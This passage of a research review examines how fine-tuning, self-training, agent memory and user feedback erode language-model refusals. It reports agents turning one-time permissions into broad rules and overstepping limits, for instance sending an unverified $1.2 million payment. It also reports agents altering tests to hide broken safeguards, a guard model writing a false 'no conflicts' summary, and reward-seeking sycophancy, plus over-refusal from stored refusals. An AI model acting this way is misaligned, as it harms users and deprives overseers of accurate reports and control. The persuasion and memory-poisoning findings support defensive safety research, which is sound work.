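Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran a similar experiment and reported harmful compliance separately after each stage. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on code completion, German-language summaries and science questions, in all six orders, again with 5,000 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of 240 harmful requests that each model fulfilled. Before this training, Llama fulfilled 5.8% and Mistral 52.1%.

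| Order of training | Llama, after each task | Mistral, after each task |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4, 30.4, 43.3 | 59.2, 72.5, 76.2 |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4, 22.1, 19.6 | 65.4, 72.9, 57.9 |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7, 30.4, 52.1 | 68.3, 66.2, 74.6 |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4, 34.6, 33.8 | 59.2, 75.0, 73.8 |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7, 38.8, 24.6 | 68.3, 75.8, 67.1 |
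| Science, code, summaries | 10.4, 22.1, 27.9 | 65.4, 62.5, 62.5 |

Both models ended less safe than they started in every task order, but the average loss was smaller than the sum of each task's effect when it came first. Code raised Llama's harmful compliance by 24.6 points, summaries by 22.9 and science by 4.6. Added together, these would have taken Llama from 5.8% to 57.9%, but it ended at 33.5% on average. For Mistral, the same sum gives 88.7%, but the actual average was 68.7%. Some later updates reversed part of the damage, as when code training lowered Llama's rate from 38.8% to 24.6%.

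Some of the refusals that Llama lost were mistaken. It originally refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, and after the three tasks it refused about 12%. Training had made it less likely to refuse in general, which corrected this fault but created a worse one, since it also refused fewer harmful requests.

### When the order matters

Llama ended at 19.6% after training on 15,000 examples in one order and at 52.1% after training on the same examples in another. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one order with three seeds, the results typically varied by only 2 or 3 points, so the gap probably comes from the order rather than chance. The last task seems to have mattered most, since both models did worst on average when science came last and best when code did.

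Guo and colleagues found a much smaller effect of task order. Their unprotected Llama ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders, and with five runs per order, that difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Their result looks more like cumulative erosion, but they didn't measure how much legal or programming training alone would have weakened safety. Perhaps order mattered more in the other experiment because its tasks required very different kinds of answers.

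Two checkpoints with the same refusal rate can also respond quite differently to the same update because of how they were trained earlier. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examined models trained on safety text at the very end of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, this text had not made them refuse more often. But the next round of training, on preferred and rejected answers, removed far fewer of their refusals. The safety text had this effect only when it came last, and it also preserved unwanted refusals of harmless requests.

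None of these experiments tested a slippery slope from mild to severe harm, because code, summaries and science questions are all harmless. The researchers also didn't compare a gradual condition with an abrupt one.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado came closest to comparing several small updates with one large one, though they didn't set out to do so. In a side experiment, they split 5,000 code examples into three parts and trained on them one after another. Llama's harmful compliance rose by 22.9 points, about the same as the 24.6-point rise after training on all 5,000 in one stage. Mistral's rose by 17.5 points, compared with 7.1 in one stage. Each part had its own adapter, and the split experiment used only one seed, so the Mistral result justifies a proper test but doesn't show that small updates are worse.

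### Models that train themselves

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the training data. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that generate their own training data. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming problems and tries to solve them. It is rewarded for setting problems at a useful difficulty and for solving them correctly. A computer checks the answers by running the code, and no person supplies examples.

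Shao and colleagues tested four Absolute-Zero models before and after self-training. On HarmBench, the share of safe responses fell in all four, by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. The drop was much larger for requests for malicious code, which they tested on two models. The smaller model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6% (from 50 of 160 requests to one), and the larger model's fell from 32.5% to 5.0%. Nobody had trained either model to write malware, but practice at solving programming problems may have taught them to write code whenever they were asked for it.

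The team also ran self-training for 200 steps on two 7-billion-parameter models and measured safety every ten steps. They describe the result as "a gradual but persistent erosion", with each step contributing, but their measurements probably can't show this. In the before-and-after comparison, the 7-billion-parameter base model lost 4.5 points on HarmBench, which is 18 of 400 requests. If the 200-step run had a similar loss spread evenly, it would lose less than one request per ten-step interval, too few to tell a steady decline from a few sudden drops. The published curves are also smoothed, which makes any sudden drop look gradual.

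Another difficulty is that Absolute-Zero starts from base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants and so have little safety commitment to lose. Some of their answers may have counted as "safe" only because the models weren't capable enough to give harmful ones. A more capable model would then look less safe even if it were no more willing to help with harmful requests.

SEAgent is a better example of an agent losing refusals. It operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and it trains on tasks that become harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues gave it 140 risky tasks before and after self-training, and the share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Greater skill could explain part of this, because a better agent finishes more of the tasks it attempts. But the agent also tried to do unsafe things more often, and it carried out kinds of instructions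 it had previously refused. For instance, it began editing a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to shock viewers.

The harm varied by type of task. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving fraudulent websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on those involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. These figures are imprecise because each category had only about 14 tasks. Shao and colleagues tested SEAgent only at the beginning and the end, so it's unclear whether its safety declined steadily or dropped suddenly.

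### Smooth decline or sudden collapse

An overseer would get some warning if refusals weakened steadily, but there is some reason to expect a sudden collapse instead. Peng and colleagues found in 2024 that they could change a safety-trained model's weights by a certain amount with little effect on its refusals, but that the refusals broke down beyond a fairly sharp boundary. They called the region inside this boundary a "safety basin". Bach and colleagues point out that one large update might push a model out of the basin while many small ones might leave it inside.

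That would make small steps safer only if they don't keep going in the same direction. Fifty small updates that push the same way will also reach the boundary, and an overseer watching the refusal rate might see almost no change until they do.

The best evidence of sudden change comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that researchers first saw this in 2025 after training models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models went on to give malicious advice and behave deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the request said it was for teaching.

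Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested when misalignment appears during training. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, saving about eight checkpoints of each, and trained other copies on secure code for comparison. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, behaved much like its secure-code counterpart for the first eight of about 40 training steps. By then it had learned at least 93% of the task. Its behaviour then deteriorated sharply. Across all the runs that became misaligned, models had learned 93% of the task on average before the researchers could detect misalignment.

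This timing is worrying for continual learning. A developer who trains a model once can stop when it has learned the task, as Schreiber and Goldstein recommend. A system that learns from its users all year may keep receiving the same kind of example long after it has learned the task. However, Schreiber and Goldstein used deliberately bad training data. They also defined the onset as the point where the difference became statistically significant, so smaller changes may have started earlier.

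Emergent misalignment is also less common than early reports suggested. Only two of the 12 open models showed it in both runs, although Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in OpenAI's GPT-4o. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a superficial difference in the data, models instead repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. Their internal changes rose and fell throughout training, and the researchers found no reproducible turning point that predicted when misalignment would begin.

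A model's refusal rate may decline smoothly even if its response to any particular request, such as one for help stealing passwords, changes abruptly. This could happen because the rate is an average over many requests, and the model might stop refusing them at different times.

Smaller steps have helped in some experiments and not in others. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's step size to 3% of its usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. Bach and colleagues limited the size of each gradient while training Qwen-2.5-7B on four harmless tasks in a row, and harmful compliance averaged 31.2% instead of 36.7%. Both methods can also reduce how far the model moves in total, so these results don't show whether splitting the same overall change into smaller steps helps. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues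 (2026) varied the training schedule on one narrow task and found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned. This is weak evidence against the idea that the path a model takes during training affects its alignment, since other schedules might have worked.

### What carries over to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and some of the models date from 2023. None used a current frontier model; the closest were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters.

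Larger models may not be safer. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, emergent misalignment tended to be worse in larger models, and only models with more than 200 billion parameters showed it consistently. Models that started out better aligned also declined more, though this may partly be because they had more room to decline. These results all come from training on insecure code, so they are weak evidence of how large models respond to harmless updates.

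Factors other than size also affect how much refusals weaken. After training on the same three harmless tasks, in the same six orders, Google's Gemma-2-9B had an average rise in harmful compliance from 2.1% to 8.5%, while Llama-3-8B's rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. The gap may come from differences in the original safety training, which would fit the earlier finding that refusals last longer when a model has learned why a request is harmful. Frontier developers may do this training better than the makers of small open models did, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

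The training methods also differ. Most of the researchers trained adapters to copy the answers in a few thousand fixed examples, one subject at a time. Cursor's live updates to Composer, which use rewards from real users, differ in all of these ways. Absolute-Zero is the closest match because it also learns from rewards for programming, and it lost nearly all its refusals to write malicious code. But it started from base models, and its developers weren't trying to preserve those refusals. A company that updates a live product can mix safety examples into the training and reject a bad version before release. The results without these protections show what can happen when nobody uses them, so they poorly predict what will happen to a carefully run product.

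Live learning from users' objections, as in the CodeBot example, directly rewards a system for refusing less. The maths problems and German summaries in these experiments contain no information about whether refusing was a good idea, so any damage they do to refusals is a side effect. A system trained on objections could therefore lose refusals much faster than a model learning maths, even if its developers had solved the problem of forgetting.

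## How stored experience and feedback weaken refusals

An agent can start refusing less even if nobody changes its weights. It acts, receives feedback, stores a lesson and retrieves that lesson when a similar task comes along. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's response to a task x as

y = π([x; M(x)]),

where π is the language model and M(x) is the part of its memory that the agent retrieves for this task. The model π stays the same throughout. Its response changes because the same request now arrives with different text around it.

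This loop can weaken refusals at several points. If the agent stores only its successes, and counts only finished tasks or happy users as successes, then a correct refusal counts as a failure and the memory fills up with examples of going ahead. The agent may also record permission for one occasion as a general rule, or store a refusal without the reason. If it notes that it declined to send out a customer list, but not that the recipient worked for another company, it can't tell which later requests the refusal should cover.

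Retrieval adds another problem. Agents usually look for memories that resemble the new task, but two similar tasks can differ greatly in danger. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later reused the tool on medical records, where the ages and postal codes it left in could identify patients. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a similar risk with stored personal traits, where a user's impatience, for example, could loosen the safety settings of a professional tool.

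### One-time permissions stored as rules

Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested what agents learn from harmless sessions. They gave agents 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent first asked for confirmation, the user objected, for instance with "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote itself a note. The researchers then put the note into a fresh session with a high-stakes task, where looking around would reveal a reason to check before acting. A model that rated the stakes out of ten gave the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9.

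Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of episodes. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one example, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's original instruction. One was "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", although the user had been talking about a single chore. Liang and colleagues explain why this matters with a formal example. Suppose acting without confirmation is right in one context, c₀, and harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows the note "act directly in c₀" does no harm. If the note is only "act directly", the agent's rate of harmful actions becomes P(x ≠ c₀), the share of later tasks outside that context. For example, if c₀ is clean-ups and they make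 up 10% of the agent's later work, it will act wrongly in the other 90%.

Careless notes are only part of the explanation. When the researchers gave the two models the full transcript of the original session instead of a note, the models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes because they drew unwarranted conclusions from an accurate record.

Skipping a confirmation is different from helping with a harmful request, but another of the team's experiments comes closer to tolerating harm. Agents first repaired outdated software tests for correct code, where changing the test was the right fix. They then received 50 cases in which the test was correct and the code contained a broken safeguard they had no permission to edit. They should have left the test failing and reported the problem. After ten repair sessions, Sonnet 5 instead altered the test to hide the fault in 82% of episodes when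 it had its own notes, compared with 3% when it had no memory. In one case, most of the altered tests required the software to let a user with an unknown role delete things.

A single repair session produced about two-thirds of this rise, bringing the share of episodes in which Sonnet 5 hid the fault to 54%. The effect varied a lot between models. On a separate set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Fable 5's, which went from 18% to 19%. Nearly all the models came from one company, and the researchers designed the high-stakes scenarios to bring out harmful effects, so these percentages don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

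*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) gives an example of slower accumulation. A user of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, repeatedly asked it not to interrupt similar actions with extra checks, and the agent saved these preferences in its memory file. No single message was enough to cause the harm, so the paper attributes it to the whole conversation and what the agent finally stored. One conversation can't show whether the order of the messages mattered.

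### Lessons from successful work

An agent may also become less careful even when no user asks it to. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past attempts into strategies for later tasks. They ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba, for three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems. They then sent it 160 requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

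The agent refused 159 of 160 requests before the three rounds and 87 after them, while successful attacks rose from one to 33. In the other 40 replies after the rounds, the agent probably tried to help but wrote incomplete or useless code. The attack rate therefore understates the change in the agent's willingness to help. The researchers measured refusals only before the first round and after the last, so it's unclear whether the decline was gradual.

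It is also unclear how much of the drop came from the lessons themselves. Before the three rounds, the agent's instructions were one sentence telling it to be a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards they also contained the strategies, the memories and an invitation to learn from previous successful tasks. Any of these additions, or the length of the prompt, could have made refusals less likely. The wording made some difference, because refusals rose to 66.9% when the researchers told the agent to treat the same memories only as references.

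Zhao and colleagues tested whether a longer prompt alone could explain the weaker refusals. Their agents collected experience from harmless web and household tasks, then faced harmful ones. In the control condition, the researchers replaced the stored experience with an equal length of extra general instructions. The table shows the average percentage of harmful tasks that five models carried out.

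| Type of task | No stored experience | With stored experience | Equally long prompt without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 41.2 | 53.4 | 42.6 |
| Household | 23.3 | 29.9 | 22.7 |

A longer prompt alone had almost no effect in this experiment. But GPT-4o wrote the filler by adding details, clarifications and constraints to the instructions, which may have made the agents more careful. Two of the five models did slightly better on the household tasks with the filler than with the original short prompt. A fairer test would put neutral notes, such as facts about a website, where the lessons normally go and keep the same invitation to learn from them.

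The comparison between notes and transcripts in *The Memory Trap* is also evidence against length as the explanation. The notes usually did more damage, even though a transcript of a whole session is normally longer than a note about it. But SE-Agent's drop is much larger than those in the table, and nobody has run the control on that agent.

Zhao and colleagues also paid three people to examine cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the memories had supplied a procedure for doing a task but nothing about when not to do it. In other cases, including 39% of the changed responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, the memories had only helped the agent format its plan correctly. As with Absolute-Zero, those earlier "safe" responses may simply have been failed attempts.

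Safety losses from memory don't necessarily keep growing as the memory does. In these experiments, unsafe behaviour rose quickly and then mostly levelled off. In a longer run of over 800 steps, it rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, but by default they retrieved only three. That limit might explain the levelling off, since an agent with a thousand stored lessons still retrieves only three at a time.

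Stored experience can also make an agent more cautious. When the researchers added refusals of harmful tasks to the memory, the agents completed fewer harmful tasks but also fewer harmless ones, apparently because they refused too much. The agents in *The Memory Trap* similarly overreacted when users complained that earlier feedback had missed the users' mistakes. With notes from those sessions, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

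### Repeating what earned good ratings

Users' ratings can teach an agent to please people at the expense of their interests. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance to test this. Each case gave the agent a new request and a record of past interactions, with three successes, three failures and the success rate of each available action. The customer service instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. In one medical case, a person had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and breathing exercises because people had responded well to that before.

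The seven models tested gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. The researchers wrote all the experiences by hand, so this shows what agents do with a misleading record, but not how often they would build one themselves. The zero rate without memory may also be too low, because the model that judged the responses was told to assess whether *memory* had led the agent to a bad decision, and an agent without memory could hardly fail that test.

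In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 40 cases of the same design on 11 newer models. Several of these researchers had worked on the earlier study. Their report describes agents filling their own memories, but it also says each case came with a list of experiences, so the records were probably handwritten again. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses.

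| Area | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

Memory explains nearly all of the unsafe behaviour in customer service but only part of it in sales, where the cases evidently led agents to act unsafely even without a misleading record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any area, with or without memory. With memory, the other ten models had overall unsafe response rates between 62.5% and 80%, so even the newer ones were often unsafe.

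The same report includes a more encouraging result from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent spent 48 hours there and revised the file that guided its behaviour. When the researchers gave this file to four models, the success rate of attacks using instructions hidden in web pages fell by 3 to 20 percentage points. Many popular posts on the site were about security, so the agent had probably picked up useful warnings.

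Shao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Qwen2.5-72B played both the agent and its customers, and the agent stored the rating it received after each reply. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave the agent ten test queries. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had given a refund after an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

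An overseer watching for a gradual decline would have had no warning of this. But ten queries give only a rough measure, and one simulated history can't show how often such a collapse would happen. It's also unclear how the agent earned its ratings, because the evaluator's instructions printed in the paper don't fit a simulation about refunds. They are about selling a drone, and they reserve high ratings for a salesperson who lies about it.

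### How well trained-in behaviour holds up

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether strong training before release would withstand misleading rewards afterwards. In one setting, an agent learned from its own rewards. In the other, agents also learned from each other.

In the first, agents solved maths problems and could use a programming tool. Using the tool cost 0.7 units, and reasoning without it cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. An agent that could solve an easy problem either way therefore netted 1.0 units without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points (0.5/5).

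The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool when appropriate. One learned from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and the other from rewards for correct answers and tool use (GRPO). They gave each agent up to five rounds of experience with easy problems, then tested it on 157 hard ones.

| Model | Tool use, before and after five rounds | Accuracy, before and after five rounds |
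|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2%, 24.8% | 54.8%, 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2%, 28.7% | 62.4%, 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3%, 17.2% | 59.2%, 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6%, 47.1% | 32.5%, 25.5% |

Training raised tool use at the start, but tool use then fell more in both trained versions than in the original model. The GRPO version ended up using the tool least. The effect on accuracy is less certain, because the original model's drop was seven questions, which could easily be chance.

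In the figures from Han and colleagues, tool use in the original Qwen model and the DPO version fell most between the first and second rounds. The GRPO version's tool use fell most in the first round, then kept falling by smaller amounts. These figures don't support the sudden change suggested by the name "tipping process", or Han and colleagues' report that tool use in the Qwen models fell most sharply between the second and third rounds.

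In the second setting, eight copies of Qwen3-8B played a game that rewarded collusion only if enough of them joined in. When four were enough, training cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion then grew if two or four participants were enough and declined if six or eight were needed, because the agents were learning to do whatever had been rewarded. Training held up better in a separate bargaining game. Over six rounds, agents trained with DPO mostly kept to their assigned side, while the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly abandoned it.

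None of these games involved a clearly harmful request. Skipping a maths tool is a mistake at worst, and in the paper's sample prompt for the collusion game, "colluding" means investing in a fund that can make everyone richer. The experiments show that a few rewards in an agent's recent history can outweigh a trained preference, but they didn't test refusals of serious harm, which may be more deeply trained.

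### Learning from people who object

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's CodeBot example assumes that people who object to a refusal are often legitimate users. Learning from their satisfaction can still be dangerous, as some invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose 900 authorised security testers and 100 attackers ask an assistant for code that can break into a computer system, and it refuses them all. If 40% of the testers and 20% of the attackers object, 360 testers and 20 attackers do so. An objection is therefore evidence of good intentions, since it raises the chance that someone is legitimate from 90% to about 95%.

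Whether that is high enough depends on how much damage an attacker can do. Say that helping a tester does one unit of good and helping an attacker does 50 units of harm. If p is the chance that the person is legitimate, helping is worthwhile on average only when

p − 50(1 − p) > 0,

which means p must be above about 98%. The assistant should therefore keep refusing the objectors, unless it can check who they are. Their satisfaction would teach it the opposite:

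| What the assistant does | Satisfied users | Attackers helped | Good minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps those who object | 380 | 20 | −640 |
| Helps everyone | 1,000 | 100 | −4,100 |

An attacker who gets working code is as satisfied as a tester, and the people harmed by the attack don't rate the conversation. Measured satisfaction therefore rises with each step down the table, and a system that learns only from satisfaction would first learn to give in to objections and then to stop refusing at all. Attackers could speed this up by learning to object. If all 100 attackers objected, only 78% of objectors would be legitimate.

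If an attacker could instead do only five units of harm, helping those who object would do 260 units more good than harm, and the original refusals would have been too strict. Satisfaction scores would look the same in both situations, so an overseer can't use them to tell whether the assistant is correcting over-refusal or becoming dangerous.

The Oxford group makes this argument about weight changes and reports no experiment. A memory-based agent could learn the same lesson from a record showing that users were happy when it gave in and unhappy when it didn't. None of the experiments described here tested either version by mixing honest and dishonest objectors and tracking how often the agent refused.

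Some of these studies tested parts of the argument. In *The Memory Trap*, a reasonable complaint about too many confirmations made agents less careful with serious tasks, but the users were all honest and weren't objecting to a refusal. In the refund simulation, one good rating seemed to change the agent's behaviour, but nobody measured refusals of dangerous requests. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing whether feedback can weaken refusals by changing a model's weights. They trained models on responses preferred by simulated biased users, and the models became less honest. That supports the idea that pleasing users can damage a trained commitment, but honesty and refusal may not weaken in the same way. A direct test would need to include attackers among the users who object to refusals, because an agent that gives in to honest users may be doing the right thing.

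## Whether one decision changes the next

A slippery slope is a chain of decisions in which each one makes the next easier. The basic question is whether one decision makes a later violation more likely when everything else stays the same. The memory experiments mostly don't answer this, because they gave an agent a whole set of notes or ratings at once. Several studies from 2026 instead isolated a single decision, made either by the agent itself or by a teammate.

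### A correct decision before a wrong one

In some AI systems, a large model in the cloud plans the work and a small model on the user's device handles private data. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model as a guard. The small model received the cloud model's requests one at a time and could carry out each one, skip it or ask the user.

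In one task, the guard deleted old files but was supposed to keep any file under a legal hold, meaning that a court case may need it. The legal department had since lifted the hold on some files, so deleting those was correct. Tian and colleagues call these files look-alikes because their records resemble those of files still on hold. Two other tasks followed the same pattern, one with refunds above an approval limit and the other with software packages that might still be in use.

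Every list had ten items, and the seventh was always restricted. The third was a look-alike in one version of the list and an ordinary item in the other, and nothing else differed. The effect of the look-alike is

Δ = P(violation | look-alike) − P(violation | ordinary item),

where a violation means carrying out the request on the restricted seventh item. A guard that judged every item by its own record would have a Δ of zero. Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5 committed a violation in 84 of 1,536 sessions with an ordinary third item and in 813 of 1,536 with a look-alike, so its Δ was (813 − 84)/1,536, or about 0.47.

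The comparison with an ordinary item matters because agents can overstep their permissions without any precedent. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found that the more capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs when a task offered a tempting shortcut. They didn't vary an earlier decision, so their figures can't show whether one overstep led to another.

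The table shows the safe rate, which is the percentage of sessions without a violation, for all 13 models that Tian and colleagues tested.

| Model | After an ordinary item | After a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 94.5 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.0 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5 | 76.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 99.5 | 85.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 77.6 | 67.2 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 92.2 | 82.8 |
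| granite-4.2-8B | 94.8 | 85.9 |
| Jais-3-7B | 99.6 | 90.9 |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 99.9 | 94.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 100.0 | 99.7 |

These figures overstate how general the effect is, because they come from whichever sampling settings produced the largest effect in each model. (Sampling settings control how randomly a model chooses its words.) When all the models used the same settings, eight showed a clear effect, while Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B showed none.

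The models are also small, with 2.5 to 36 billion parameters, and the guards had to infer the rule about restricted items because the instructions never stated it. The unstated rule can't be the whole explanation, though. In a separate test set in a phone company's customer service, the researchers gave the models an explicit rule about when an agent may not lift a line's suspension and let them reason before acting. Nemotron-3.5 still broke the rule in 237 of 384 sessions after correctly lifting a similar suspension, compared with 18 of 384 after a different kind of permitted change.

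### What the guard carries over

To find out which part of the history mattered, Tian and colleagues took sessions in which the guard had released the look-alike, changed that one action to a skip, and reran the model from the restricted item. The guard became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had already found that agents tend to imitate their own earlier replies. In the guards, this tendency was much stronger between items that resembled each other.

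Deleting the look-alike from the history cut the probability of a violation by more than 90% in two Qwen models. The cut was less than a third in Nemotron-Cascade-2 and GLM-4.7-Flash, which also broke the rule fairly often without a look-alike. When the researchers instead wrote each item's status next to it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared in every model they tested.

In two Qwen models, internal activity still distinguished the restricted item from an ordinary one after the look-alike, so the guards hadn't simply overlooked the restriction. But when the researchers asked for a one-word verdict before each action, most of the models that then released the restricted item labeled it allowed. They seem to have applied the look-alike's permission to the restricted one.

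The mistake was also more likely when the look-alike was similar in amount to the restricted refund. With a restricted refund of $2,400, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly approved it in 14% of sessions after a $210 look-alike, 21% after one of $800 and 56% after one of $2,150. A series of rising approvals might therefore do harm if the last amount is close to the restricted one. However, a single look-alike of $8,000 raised the rate to 70%, so the model could make the mistake without a gradual build-up.

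### Why an audit finds no earlier fault

In these sessions, the first wrong step can be the violation itself, so investigators may miss the cause if they trace the failure back only to that step, as they often do. The guard was right to delete the look-alike, and everything else it did before it reached the restricted file was also correct. An overseer could have made the violation less likely by blocking the earlier deletion, but only by overruling a correct decision. Investigators can find the cause only by running the same list with a different third item and comparing the results.

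The guard's summary can also be misleading. After deleting a file that was still on hold, IBM's granite-4.2-8B wrote in its closing summary, "No legal hold conflicts encountered", and stated that the file had been released, when only the look-alike had been. An auditor who relied on such summaries could miss the violation.

A refused request can also come back. If a guard releases an item with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in N attempts is

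1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.05, the chance of at least one failure passes one half at the 14th attempt. Tian and colleagues sent the same restricted request ten times, each time in a new session. Nemotron-3.5 released the item at least once in 18% of cases when the list had no look-alike and in 75% when it had one. No memory carried over between sessions, so the extra attempts gave the guard more chances to fail but did not change its behaviour.

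### Training the effect away

Tian and colleagues' remedy, Paired Decision Distillation, trains an affected guard to copy the decisions of a model that barely shows the effect. The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, worked through 384 lists containing both a restricted item and a look-alike, in either order, and 384 matching lists in which the restriction had been lifted. A student that refused every item with a restriction mark would therefore contradict many of the teacher's decisions. Training used only four decisions per conversation, including those on the look-alike and the restricted item, and stored the result in a LoRA adapter.

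The researchers trained eleven guards this way. On new lists, all of them had a safe rate of at least 99.9% after a look-alike and carried out the permitted requests at least as often as before. The fix depended on including look-alikes that the teacher had released. Without them, granite-4.2-8B had a safe rate of 42.1%, below its 81.8% with no extra training. The results also depended on the teacher. Three guards trained on Nemotron-3.5's actions had safe rates below 40%.

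The trained guards lost little on tests of general knowledge and didn't refuse harmless requests more often, but results on following instructions were mixed. For two of the eleven guards, the fix also didn't carry over to kinds of task missing from the training. A developer would therefore need to repeat the comparison whenever the guard is used for a new kind of task.

### What happens after a refusal

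An earlier refusal can also change the next decision. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original experiment on people, published in 1975, this raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50.0%.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested this technique on nine models. The small request asked for an opinion on which institution of a certain kind deserved a certain criticism. The large one asked the model to rank all such institutions, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed. Jordan used 60 pairs of requests and ran each one ten times per condition. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of four models granted the small request.

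| Model | Asked directly | After answering a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

After the larger request, Opus 5 became more than twice as willing to comply, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost stopped complying. But Gemini's compliance fell just as far after it answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, so the drop may have had nothing to do with refusing. All nine models complied more often after the larger request than after the harmless question. Whether the technique appears to work therefore depends partly on what the larger request is compared with.

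The result for one model is a poor predictor of the result for another, even from the same developer. Three other Anthropic models also became more willing, but Haiku 4.5 became less so. Psychology also supports more than one prediction. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) notes that people's earlier behaviour can lead them to act consistently with it, feel entitled to be selfish after a good deed, or try to make up for a bad one.

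*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that human persuasion techniques raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% on average, over 126,000 conversations with three models. Some human techniques therefore work on language models, but an average can hide differences between techniques and between models. Researchers still need to test each technique in each model family, and preferably in each model.

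Jordan's small requests were mild questions of judgement, so granting them did little harm. The technique did not significantly increase compliance with requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, and Opus 5's compliance with those fell by 13.3 percentage points. These results are therefore weak evidence that refusing one dangerous request makes a model more likely to grant another.

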